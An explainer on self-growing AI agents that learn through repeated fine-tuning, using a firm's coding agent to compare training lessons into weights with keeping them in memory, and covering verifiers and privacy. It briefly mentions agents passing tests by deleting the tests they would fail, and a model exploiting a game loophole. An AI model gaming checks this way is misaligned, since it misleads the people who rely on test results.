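# Self-growing AI agents: learning from tasks and documents through repeated fine-tuning

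## What a self-growing agent is and how its learning cycle runs

A language model in everyday use normally learns nothing lasting from its work. Its developers train, freeze, test and release it, and its internal numbers then stay the same however many requests it handles. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer for general readers, points out that praise in a chat doesn't change those numbers. A chatbot that seems to remember its user is only looking up notes in a separate database. Developers make new versions in a separate phase. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), the developer usually collects feedback, trains a new version, evaluates it and only then replaces the old one.

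An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it take actions such as opening files and running commands, read the results and try again. In a self-growing agent, the model is repeatedly trained further on the agent's own checked work and on documents it has read, so that each version starts from what earlier versions learned.

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the broader term "self-evolving agent" for any agent that changes its own parameters, context, tools or architecture based on its own attempts or the feedback on them, in order to do better later. Gao and colleagues set three conditions: the change must come from experience, it must last and alter behaviour, and the system must do some exploring or learning on its own initiative. Hardly any system fully meets the last condition. They call evolution without human intervention an aspiration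 and count systems that still rely on people as early forms.

A firm's coding agent might handle 10,000 tasks a day, fixing bugs, adding small features and repairing old code. Software tests check the results, and the firm gives the agent its internal manuals. One page of those manuals requires every change to the payments database to go through an in-house command, `migrate-safe`, a rule no outsider could guess. On Monday the agent uses the ordinary command, fails the tests, tries a variation, fails again, finds the manual page and succeeds on its third try. On Tuesday it gets a similar task and makes the same mistake.

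*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes this pattern as normal for deployed agents. *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, from the newsletter Gradient Flow, adds that such a system is often no better on day 500 than on day one. This is an odd waste, because feedback is already available when code compiles or fails, tests pass or fail, and a developer keeps or rewrites the agent's patch.

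### Weights, context and training

Weights are the numbers inside a model that determine how it responds to a text. They start out random, and training adjusts them until the responses are useful. Composer 2.5, a coding model from the company Cursor, has 1.04 trillion weights, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, and uses 32 billion of them for any one token (a word or piece of a word). The context is the text the model can read during a task, including the request, the files it has opened and the output of the last test. Composer 2.5 can take in up to 200,000 tokens of context. When Monday's payments task ends, the model loses that context, and its weights have not changed.

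A training step shows the model a piece of text, measures how badly the model predicted it, and moves each trainable weight slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. In symbols,

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $L$ for the loss, a measure of error. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of each step. Suppose the correct next word is `migrate-safe` and the model gives it a 20% chance. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of that chance, about 1.61. One step might raise the chance to 22% and lower the loss to 1.51. A training run repeats such steps on many texts. The model uses the same weights for everything else it does, so each step can also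 disturb older abilities.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data, and it comes in two main kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example texts, such as the commands from Monday's successful third try. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, something scores them, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. For example, if the agent makes four attempts to fix a bug, the two that pass the tests might score 1 and the two that fail 0, and training then favours what the model wrote in the passing attempts over what it wrote in the failing ones. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a good example to copy, as supervised fine-tuning does, but the model learns very little from a task on which every attempt scores 0.

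A trajectory is the full record of what the agent saw, wrote and did in one attempt. A verifier is whatever decides whether an attempt is good enough to learn from. At the firm, this is mostly the test suite.

Training can leave a model's original weights fixed and adjust only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Transformer compares to a sticky note in a cookbook. Where the model has a large grid of weights $W$, LoRA uses $W + BA$ and trains only the two thin grids $B$ and $A$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights, while $B$ and $A$ with width 16 have 131,072 in total, less than 1% as many. The firm could give its payments team an adapter and later remove it without changing the underlying model.

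A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. If the firm keeps the checkpoint of version 7, it can go back to that version when version 8 has problems.

On-policy data is training data produced by the same version of the model that is being trained. When version 7 is in training, its own attempts are on-policy, while version 3's old attempts and a human developer's solutions are off-policy. On-policy data matters because it contains the mistakes the model currently makes. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor say they retrain quickly partly to keep the data on-policy, because off-policy data would make a noisy process harder and raise the risk of pushing some behaviour past the point where it still helps.

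### Where an agent can keep a lesson

The weights are one of five places where the `migrate-safe` lesson could end up.

- The weights: after training, the model writes `migrate-safe` without a reminder.
- The context: the manual page, or a developer's correction, sits in the text of the current task and helps until that text is gone.
- External memory: the agent files a note outside the model ("when changing the payments database, use `migrate-safe`"), and a search brings it back into the context when a similar task comes up.
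- The program around the model, which engineers call the scaffold or harness: someone rewrites it so that the agent always opens the payments manual before a database task.
- The tools: someone changes the ordinary command so that it refuses to run on the payments database and names the right one.

A person can make the last two changes, and so can an agent with permission to edit its own code.

External memory alone can improve an agent considerably. Tablan and colleagues gave a model with fixed weights a store of short when-then rules and ran it on 97 simulated bank customer-service tasks, four times each. When the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, its success rate was 1.6 times that of the same agent without the store. The ratio rose to 2.6 when the agent also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The test design somewhat favors memory, since the agent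 repeated the same tasks and could reuse an answer it had just received.

Taking notes does not automatically make a model more skilled, though. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that leading models showed no improvement across 30 playthroughs of an obscure and complicated board game, even though they could take notes. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the testers have since banned.

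Training is the standard way to put a lesson into a model's weights, but in a recent experiment a model edited its weights without training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers and a limited number of test runs, and blocked every tool for computing gradients. The model found that many of its answers ran on until they hit the length limit, and it worked out new values for some of its weights by reasoning. Its best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 unseen mathematics problems. In five of the first eight sessions that included a check on reserved problems, it withdrew its edit. Every session began from the original weights, so the edits did not build on one another as they would in a self-growing agent.

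### What counts as continual learning

An agent is a continual learner if it receives persistent updates during deployment in any of the five places. Continual learners vary in effectiveness. An effective one keeps receiving such updates, gains useful knowledge and abilities from them efficiently, and does not catastrophically lose the abilities it already had.

Persistence and forgetting are separate conditions. A correction that disappears with Monday's context never persisted, whereas an agent forgets when a later training run overwrites an ability it had kept for months. The last condition cannot require perfect retention, because people forget too. The firm would hardly mind if its agent got worse at a programming language that nobody there uses any more, but it would mind very much if the agent stopped writing code that runs.

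Research on lifelong learning, another name for the same field, has long used a similar idea. *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines lifelong learning as the ability to acquire, integrate and retain knowledge without forgetting what came before. The paper contrasts catastrophic forgetting with the opposite failure, loss of plasticity, in which a system can no longer adapt to anything new. A frozen model is the extreme case of lost plasticity, because it keeps everything it has learned but cannot learn more.

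By this definition, even an agent that keeps a growing file of notes is a continual learner, though perhaps a weak one. The self-growing agent is the more demanding case, in which fine-tuning stores the lessons in the model's weights.

### One pass through the cycle

Gao and colleagues write the step from one version of an agent to the next as

$$\Pi_{j+1} = f(\Pi_j, \tau_j, r_j),$$

where $\Pi_j$ is the whole agent at step $j$ (its model, context, tools and program), $\tau_j$ is the trajectory it produced and $r_j$ is the feedback on that trajectory. In a self-growing agent $f$ is mainly a training run, and it takes in thousands of trajectories at once. Nearly all the engineering hides inside $f$.

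At the firm, version 7 spends Monday on its 10,000 tasks while the program around it saves every trajectory. Tests then check the results, and, say, 6,000 attempts pass. Many of these only repeat what the model already does reliably, and a few may have passed because the agent deleted a test it would have failed. The firm therefore drops the repetitive and suspicious attempts and keeps perhaps 1,500 for training, including the payments task.

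The firm must then convert these records into training data. The payments trajectory contains two failed tries, and a model trained to reproduce the whole record would learn those too. The firm might keep only the third try as an example to copy, or keep all three with their scores if it plans to use reinforcement learning. It must also convert the manuals, for instance by turning a page of rules into questions, answers and practice tasks.

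Training starts from the checkpoint of version 7 and produces a candidate for version 8. The firm tests the candidate on tasks held out of the training data and on older work that version 7 could do, because the model may have learned `migrate-safe` but become worse at something else. If the candidate passes both tests, the firm releases it with its weights fixed, and its work over the following days becomes the raw material for version 9. The agent therefore grows through discrete updates, whereas in continuous learning each experience could change the system immediately, while it keeps working.

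Cursor runs such a cycle on a large scale. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, each round collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, turns the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. The engineers then run the new version through their test suites and deploy it if they see no significant regression. A round takes about five hours, so the cycle can run several times a day. A live comparison on Composer 1.5 showed modest gains. The agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

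*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller system that works the same way with fewer parts. It used Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, and two graphics processors, one to run the agent and one to train it. The agent had to obey a set of rules while a second model, which adapted as the agent improved, tried to talk it into breaking them. A verifier scored each conversation, a store kept it for reuse, the trainer updated a LoRA adapter, and the server loaded the new adapter without stopping. The experiment used 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, with a checkpoint after each group.

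Without training, the model followed the rules 27.2% of the time. With the best of three training methods, it followed them 61.2% of the time on groups it had not yet reached, compared with 28.3% for a model that only had earlier examples in its context. With one of the methods, results improved as conversations stayed in the store for up to 25 updates, but training became unstable when they stayed longer, because by then they came from an outdated version of the model. The experiment covered only one narrow task and one small model. The published algorithm also has no test between training and loading, and the firm could not responsibly skip that step.

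How often the firm should run its own cycle depends on how much clean feedback it gathers. If an average task takes 100,000 tokens, the firm's 10,000 daily tasks produce a billion tokens, so it would need several days to collect what Cursor uses in one round. Daily rounds may still be possible, because test results are probably less noisy than users' reactions and Fallah and colleagues got a large effect from 100 scenarios. A weekly round looks like the safer first guess.

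The "self" in self-growing refers mostly to where the lessons come from, since people still run much of the training. The blogger Sean Goedecke argues that the hard part of this kind of learning is automating it, because methods for updating a model on its own outputs already exist but training runs need constant human intervention. At the firm, engineers would still decide which 1,500 records to keep, stop a run that was going wrong and approve version 8.

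## Deciding whether a lesson belongs in the weights or in memory

Before the firm trains anything, it has to decide which lessons need training. A developer could add the `migrate-safe` rule to the agent's notes in a minute, and the agent could use it on the next task. Training the same rule into version 8 takes examples, computing time and a full set of tests, and it may weaken the agent's older abilities.

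*Cortex* (2026), which studies how to move context into weights, defines a measurement that helps with this choice. The context gap is a model's performance with a helpful text in its context minus its performance without that text. Suppose version 7 completes 90% of payments tasks with the manual page and 30% without it. The gap is 60 points, so the model can use the rule but hasn't retained it. The firm can supply the page every time or try to close the gap by training. If version 7 fails most payments tasks even with the page, a better note probably won't help much, and the agent needs practice or demonstrations.

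### Speed and cost

A note takes effect on the next task, while even Cursor's quick training cycle takes about five hours. But the agent must find and read the note every time it needs the lesson, a step called retrieval. Training takes a lot of compute once, and afterwards the lesson takes up no context.

*Route to Remember* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested both options on a model with 9 billion weights, using 1,438 questions about the long conversation histories of eight users. One version retrieved facts from a store. Another had a separate LoRA adapter for each user and answered with no history in its context. To train an adapter, the researchers let the adapted model answer a question, then trained it to choose words more like the original model, which could see the user's recent history.

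The adapters answered 59.9% of the questions correctly and retrieval answered 47.8%. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same material reached only 36.9%, so a poor result with one training method doesn't show that weights are unsuitable for storing facts. But when Fang and colleagues repeated questions 80 sessions later, the adapters' accuracy had fallen to 32.4% and retrieval's to 40.1%. Retrieval became more accurate than the adapters after roughly 20 sessions.

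They also estimated how many questions an adapter must answer before it breaks even on tokens. Compared with putting the whole history into the context each time, it breaks even after about 600 questions. Compared with retrieval, which reads only a few facts, it takes on the order of 100,000. Both figures count the text that the models read and wrote, but leave out the training run itself. By the second figure, a body of lessons that the firm's agent uses 10,000 times a day would break even in about ten days, while one that it uses 20 times a day would take more than 13 years. Saving tokens is therefore a good reason to train in a lesson only if nearly every task needs it.

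### Inspection and deletion

A developer who suspects a bad note can find the line in a file and correct it, but nobody can do this with weights. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, uses the example of trying to locate a user's birthday in the weights, and gives this difficulty as one reason why most deployed agents keep their memories in stores that people can inspect. Another survey, *Learning to Remember* (2026), recommends that anyone who stores memories in weights for sensitive uses also keep outside records of where each lesson came from, a log of edits, and tests for unintended side effects.

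It is also hard to detect missing information when facts are stored in weights. If a memory search for a user's salary finds nothing, the agent can report that it has no record. The adapters that Fang and colleagues trained sometimes produced a specific, made-up salary instead. The model declined to answer only because its training included examples in which the right answer was a refusal. Without those examples, its accuracy on questions about unrecorded facts fell from 88% to 1%.

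Deleting a lesson from weights is harder still. Retraining the model without the unwanted record is certain to work, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls this computationally infeasible for large models. "Unlearning" methods use less computation by training the existing model further so that it stops producing the information, but this may only suppress it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites several studies in which supposedly forgotten information came back when someone rephrased the question or translated it into another language. Deleting a lesson from a small adapter is easier, because the firm can discard the adapter and train a replacement without the unwanted record.

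Deleting a note can also fail to remove a fact. Many agents summarize their sessions, and a fact can survive in a summary after someone deletes the original, though a developer can at least search the summaries. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) measures these leftovers and traces each one to an original record or a summary.

### Privacy when many users share one model

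The firm can keep each customer's notes in a separate store and let the agent open only the right one. It can't divide shared weights this way. If it trains version 8 on every customer's sessions, anyone using that version might be able to extract some of another customer's data with a well-chosen prompt.

*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) finds that extraction of sensitive information rises sharply as the information appears more often in the fine-tuning data. Where the rise begins varies a lot between models and even between training runs, so the firm can't adopt a rule such as "fewer than five appearances is safe". The firm also can't rely on small training sets, which reduce the risk but don't remove it, according to *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026).

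The same study tested a defence called differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence training. It sometimes reduced leaks more than other methods, but it was unstable and could make the model less useful. *TRAP* (2026) reports a defence that lowers worst-case leakage with little loss of usefulness, in models of up to 8 billion weights. Even with these defences, customer data should not go into shared weights when a note in memory would be enough. The firm should strip names, keys and customer records from its trajectories before training, and give a customer a separate adapter if that customer's private habits must go into weights.

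### Use without retrieval

The best argument for putting a lesson in the weights is that a note helps only if the agent looks for it. On Tuesday's payments task, the ordinary command seems suitable, so the agent has no reason to search for an alternative. A model trained on the lesson can write `migrate-safe` without searching first. Existing tests rarely check for this ability. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, a benchmark that tests, among other things, whether a system brings up a new fact that is only implicitly relevant.

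Some lessons are also hard to write down. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) compared per-user adapters with retrieval and found that adapters matched a user's style better, while retrieval recalled facts better. On style, retrieval did about as well as having no history. A reviewer at the firm may recognise code that fits the house style without being able to list its rules, and hundreds of accepted patches probably teach that style better than a page of notes.

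### The case for leaving the weights alone

Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, argues that agents should do most of their learning in "token space", meaning in text. An agent's behaviour depends on both its weights and its context, so improving the context is also a form of learning. People can read the learned text, compare versions and restore an old one. Text can also explain fully what went wrong, while reinforcement learning often uses a single score for a whole attempt.

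Letta particularly emphasizes portability. A new model can read an old model's notes, but an adapter fits only the model it was trained on. The firm would face this problem every few months, whenever a better base model came out. If it has kept its trajectories, it can train a new adapter on them. That takes computing time and another round of testing, but the firm keeps the lessons.

Two of Letta's other objections have weakened. Letta says modern models are too large to store a copy of the weights for every update, but this is a much smaller problem for adapters. It also says the only notable production system that learns continually in its weights is Cursor's code-completion model, and that short completions are a narrow domain. But Cursor now retrains its full coding agent in the same way.

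One practical argument for storing lessons as text is that most of what an agent learns on the job is information about one workplace, such as where files are and which command to use, and notes can hold that. General skill can come from the developer's next model, which gets the same notes and may use them better. This plan depends on good notes, which are difficult to write because the agent has to guess what a fresh copy of itself will not know.

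It also depends on keeping the notes short. If each of the firm's 10,000 daily tasks left a 100-token note, one day's notes would fill a million-token context. Most notes would have to go into a searchable store, where the agent might not find them. Letta proposes that agents use idle time to merge notes and resolve contradictions. It also expects agents eventually to train some of their notes into weights for efficiency, so it differs from supporters of weight training largely on which method should come first and how much to emphasize each. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disagrees with Letta more deeply, arguing that context cannot replace changes to the weights.

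### The case for a mixture

*Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing experience as text first and updating the weights later. Its design has a core model, a working memory for the current task and a long-term memory for past experience. While the agent works, it stores and retrieves experiences without changing the core model. Occasionally, when enough experience has built up, it replays the stored material and trains the core model on it. This training, called consolidation, is meant to improve general abilities. Exact facts can stay in the long-term memory.

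They reject relying only on long contexts and retrieval, and they also reject relying only on constant weight updates. Long contexts take a lot of compute, models reason worse as contexts grow, and retrieval can fail when the wording of a question changes. Constant weight updates also take a lot of compute, need careful tuning and cause forgetting. They propose training rarely alongside a long-term memory, which exposes the model to the risk of forgetting on fewer occasions. The paper is a proposal without an experiment of its own, but results from Fang and colleagues provide some support. When they checked each adapter's answer against a text store and wrote a new answer if the store did not support it, accuracy rose from 59.9% to 66.1%. However, in the category of questions that contain a false premise or conflict with memory, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 66.1%.

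### New domains and drifting facts

Whether updating the weights helps may also depend on the kind of change. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) distinguishes change in space, where a model meets a new kind of task, from change in time, where the task stays the same while the world changes. The firm's agent faces the first when it starts on a new programming language and the second when the payments team renames a command.

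To test both, the study turns ordinary benchmarks into sequences. A model goes through stages in a fixed order, gets an update at each one, and after each update takes the tests for all the stages. Write $R_{i,j}$ for its score on stage $j$ after the update at stage $i$, with $R_{0,j}$ for the original model. With $K$ stages, backward and forward transfer are

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}(R_{K,k} - R_{k,k}), \qquad \text{FWT} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=2}^{K}(R_{k-1,k} - R_{0,k}).$$

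Backward transfer compares the final score on each earlier stage with the score just after the model learned it, so a negative value means forgetting. If the agent scored 70 on Python tasks just after training on them and 62 at the end, that stage would contribute −8 to the backward transfer sum. Forward transfer measures whether earlier stages helped with a stage the model had not yet reached.

The study ran eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B. Two, GEPA and ACE, improve a written prompt or playbook without changing the weights. Two use supervised fine-tuning, two use reinforcement learning, and two compress context into a small added component or temporary weight changes.

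On new domains, the model learned tool use, then financial questions, then biology, with 500 examples of each. GEPA gained almost 40% on finance during that stage, then lost nearly all of the gain during the biology stage. The best method was SDFT, a form of supervised fine-tuning that keeps the model close to its previous version. It was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

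The study tested changing facts with four monthly copies of Wikipedia. Each stage taught 500 facts that had changed, and a separate test covered facts that had not. GEPA did best on the changed facts, scoring 0.24 in the last stage, but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT did badly this time, and its score on stable facts halved from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same question, gained 1.6 points on average without a similar drop on stable facts.

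An appendix makes the damage look much less serious. Many of the "changed facts" were only formatting edits, and the scoring gave no credit for nearly correct answers. After the researchers removed these edits and allowed partial credit, SDFT no longer harmed stable facts, but it did not learn the changed ones either. The two reinforcement learning methods scored about 0.22 on the last set of changes, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. Each stage had only about 16 training steps, so the models might have learned more from a longer run.

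In a third test, which used slow drift, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. SDFT's accuracy on later years rose to about 62%, while the accuracy of GRPO and the two prompt methods fell. Each year had only 50 test reports and few later years remained by the end, so the 62% could be partly luck.

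In a fourth test, agents carried out chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, where each step depended on the one before. Both notes and training helped. A playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised an 8-billion-weight model's success rate from 0% to 40%. The playbook was not tested on a separate set of chains, so some of its gain may come from familiar chains.

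No method was best in every setting. For the firm, the results support carefully training the weights for a new kind of work and give little reason to train them on facts that change every month. But the eight methods did not include plain retrieval from a searchable store, which is the obvious choice for such facts.

In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li (2026) made that comparison. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieved text. They collected dated facts from January 2024 to October 2025, such as who ran a company on a given day, and tested models whose training data ended before 2024. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights.

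| Method | Facts from before 2024 | New facts, one date | New facts, several dates | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46.0 | 11.3 | 1.4 | 45.5 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 35.1 | 71.2 | 4.1 | 40.3 |
| Plain retrieval | 10.8 | 80.3 | 39.9 | 45.4 |
| Chronos | 50.5 | 92.4 | 63.8 | 50.6 |

Fine-tuning taught many single facts but hardly any histories, such as everyone who held a position during 2024. It also damaged some older knowledge. Three methods that edit individual facts in the weights did worse, and none scored above 11.1% on new facts with one date.

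Plain retrieval had a serious failure of its own. It did far worse than fine-tuning on older facts, apparently because the store held only recent ones and these misled the model. Chronos, the researchers' own method, addresses this by using dates. It ranks each stored fact by

$$\alpha \cdot \text{similarity} + (1-\alpha)\, e^{-\Delta/\tau},$$

where $\Delta$ is the time between the fact's date and the period in question, $\tau$ sets how quickly relevance fades, and $\alpha$ balances the two parts. It then arranges the facts on a timeline and asks the model to add older events from its own knowledge. Without that last step, GPT-4o's accuracy on older facts fell from 64.0% to 6.3%, so even this retrieval system relied on what the weights already held.

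The models are old and the fine-tuning was basic, so better training might narrow the difference. Still, the firm can fix a misleading memory store by adding dates, while fixing damaged weights takes another training run. It should keep the name `migrate-safe` in a dated note, since the payments team may rename the command. The habit of checking the payments manual before any database change is better suited to the weights, because it would still apply if the command were renamed.

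### How ENGRAM decides when a memory can go

After the firm has trained a lesson into the weights, it may still have hundreds of notes about that lesson. *ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides separately which experiences to train on and which records to remove from retrieval afterwards. The system groups records by skill. At the firm, "payments database changes" might be one skill and "repairing old tests" another.

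1. The agent collects records of its own attempts. For skills at which it is weak, a stronger model supplies demonstrations, and the system stores the successful ones.
2. A skill enters training by one of two routes. The agent may already perform it well enough, with enough records and, if the system has trained the skill before, some improvement since then. Or the store may hold at least two successful demonstration records, even if the agent always fails.
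3. The system sets some records aside for testing and trains a LoRA adapter on the rest. The adapter learns to produce the successful actions.
4. The system tests each skill twice on the reserved examples: once with the new adapter and no retrieval, and once with the original model and retrieval.
5. If the adapter does well enough, the agent uses it for that skill and stops retrieving the skill's records, apart from a few that the system may keep. Otherwise the records stay available.

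A skill can also qualify for training through demonstrations, because a rule that admitted only mastered skills would exclude those the agent most needs to learn. If version 7 of the agent fails every payments task, two successful demonstrations by a stronger model could still qualify the skill for training.

Write $A_W$ for the adapter's score without retrieval and $A_M$ for the original model's score with retrieval. A skill that contributed valid training examples can release its records only if

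$$A_W - A_M \ge \delta \quad\text{and}\quad A_W > \alpha.$$

The margin $\delta$ may be negative, which allows a small drop. The floor $\alpha$ (unrelated to the $\alpha$ in Chronos) is a minimum score.

Suppose retrieval scores 0.70, the floor is 0.50, and the firm allows a drop of 0.05, so $\delta = -0.05$. If the adapter scores 0.68, the drop is 0.02 and the score is above the floor, so the system releases the records. If it scores 0.60, the drop is 0.10, so the system keeps them. The floor matters when retrieval is poor. If retrieval scored 0.40 and the adapter 0.45, the adapter would be better, but the system would still keep the records because both fail more than half the time.

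With Qwen3-8B, ENGRAM had the highest score on four of six benchmarks and the second highest on the others. It completed 90.3% of tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household, against 89.9% for the best alternative. Its largest lead was on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. It scored 71.5 there on F1, a measure of word overlap with the right answer, against 55.8. Yang and colleagues ran all the competing methods themselves.

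They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. On ALFWorld, success fell to 85.8% when only mastered skills could enter training, to 85.1% when the trained model had no retrieval, and to 82.1% when the model had retrieval but no training. Training without retrieval beat retrieval without training on all six benchmarks, and the full system beat both. This is good evidence for combining training with retrieval, at least with small models.

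The test of memory size used 600 HotpotQA records. Three of five skills passed, which reduced the records available for retrieval by 55.2%, to 269. Yang and colleagues compared this with other ways of removing records, using the same trained model in every case.

| Policy | Records still retrievable | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 600 | 71.1 |
| Release after the test | 269 | 70.9 |
| Release at random | 269 | 67.6 |
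| Release straight after training | 13 | 66.8 |

Testing first lowered the score by 0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.6 to a gain of 0.2. Removing the same number of records at random lowered it by 3.5 points, so the choice of which records to remove mattered. But 584 of the 600 records came from the benchmark's official training answers, and an agent's own records would be messier.

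A smaller memory did not always make the agent faster. On ALFWorld, ENGRAM used 42.8% fewer input tokens than the original model with retrieval, yet took about 66 seconds per task instead of 44. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, it was 24.6% faster.

The firm would need a larger release test than some of those in the paper. In one example, a skill passed when the adapter got three of five reserved questions right and retrieval got two. With five questions, a single answer moves the score by 20 points, so the test cannot detect a 5-point drop. At scores near 0.70, the firm might need several hundred test tasks per skill to measure a 5-point difference reliably. The main experiments trained the adapter in a single batch, so they don't show whether a released skill still works after ten more updates.

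Yang and colleagues moved the released records into an archive, where the agent could no longer retrieve them. The firm should also archive its released records rather than delete them, because it may need them if a later version loses the skill. If a customer asks for their data to be deleted, though, the firm must also delete it from the archive. Even then, the firm will still have an adapter that learned from that data.

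## Learning from the agent's own verified work

Most of the firm's training data can come from work the agent does anyway, since the test suite already sorts it into passes and failures. The simplest way to learn from these results is a loop.

1. The agent makes several attempts at each task.
2. A verifier accepts or rejects each attempt.
3. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the accepted attempts.
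4. The new version makes the next batch of attempts, and the loop starts again.

Engineers call the first two steps rejection sampling and the whole loop rejection fine-tuning. Repeated attempts matter most on hard tasks. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 5% chance of producing a good example in one attempt and a 56% chance of producing at least one in sixteen attempts. A customer's task normally gets only one attempt, so to get more, the firm would have to restore a copy of the code as it stood before the task and let the agent try again.

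### From STaR to phone agents

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this loop in *STaR*, before today's agents existed. They started with a few worked examples and a large set of questions that had answers but no working. They had the model write out its reasoning for each question, trained it on the reasoning that led to right answers, and repeated the process. They also gave the model some answers as hints and asked for reasoning that reached them. Hints provide training data on questions the model can't solve, but a model that is given the answer may invent a bad argument for it.

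*Beyond Human Data* (2023) used a similar method, ReST-EM, on mathematics and programming problems. "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. In ReST-EM, one step collects attempts that score well and the other trains the model to make them more likely. This improved the model without making it worse at other tasks, but the researchers had to watch for overfitting, in which a model learns its training problems too closely and does less well on new ones. They also needed a way to score the answers and people to collect the problems.

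*UI-Voyager* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the loop to an agent with 4 billion weights that operates Android apps by tapping, swiping and typing. A generator made new tasks by changing details such as dates, quantities and file names in existing templates. A program checked the state of the apps after each attempt, and the agent trained only on successful attempts. Over three rounds, its success rate on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks, rose from 37% to 73%. Models of several sizes supplied the attempts for the first round, so part of the gain probably came from larger models' work.

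### Why this is reinforcement learning

Rejection fine-tuning looks like copying, but it is also a simple form of reinforcement learning with a score of 1 for accepted attempts and 0 for the rest. Write $\pi(\tau)$ for the probability that the model produces trajectory $\tau$, and $R(\tau)$ for its score. The change in the weights that raises the average score fastest is

$$\nabla \sum_\tau \pi(\tau)R(\tau) = \sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla\log\pi(\tau).$$

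The right-hand side is an average over the model's own attempts. Each attempt contributes its score times $\nabla\log\pi(\tau)$, the direction that makes that attempt more likely. Supervised fine-tuning on the attempt moves the weights in the same direction. If failures score 0, they drop out of the sum, leaving fine-tuning on the successes. The match is exact only for the first training step, because later steps use attempts from a slightly older version of the model.

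*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes STaR and ReST-EM in these terms and explains why dropping the failures keeps training stable. Training against a bad example can go on making it less likely forever, which can ruin the model, whereas training toward a good example is limited because its probability can't exceed 1.

The formula also implies a bias towards easy tasks. If the agent makes 20 attempts at each of two tasks and succeeds 90% of the time on one and 5% on the other, it produces 18 examples of the first and one of the second. The firm should therefore limit how many successes it keeps per task.

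A score of 0 only ignores a failure. To push the model away from failures, a method has to give them a negative score, as GRPO does by comparing attempts at the same task. It gives attempt $i$ the value

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's score, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. If one of four attempts passes, the pass gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all four pass or all four fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

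### What each verifier misses

Both methods reinforce whatever the verifier accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in the automatic verifiers that developers use for training. The table combines its findings with some likely errors in users' reactions, which Cursor uses as rewards.

| Verifier | Wrong work it may accept | Right work it may reject |
|---|---|---|
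| Answer checker | Little, on mathematics | Correct answers in another format, such as 0.5 for 1/2 |
| Test suite | Code with a bug that no test covers | Correct code that a faulty test contradicts |
| Proof checker | A valid proof of a wrongly stated theorem | Good reasoning about a theorem whose formal version is unprovable |
| Task outcome | A correct result that the agent reached by bad steps | A good result in a form the checking program does not expect |
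| Users' reactions | Plausible code that fails later | Good code, if the user has changed the request |
| Another model | Wrong answers with a convincing style | Unusual but correct answers |

On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers.

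Test suites more often err by accepting wrong patches. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker searched for wrong patches that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. An ordinary agent doesn't search for such patches deliberately, so the figure doesn't estimate the firm's error rate, but it shows how much the tests leave unchecked. Asking a language model to write extra tests may not help, because 61.9% of the model-written tests in the same study were defective and rejected the correct patch.

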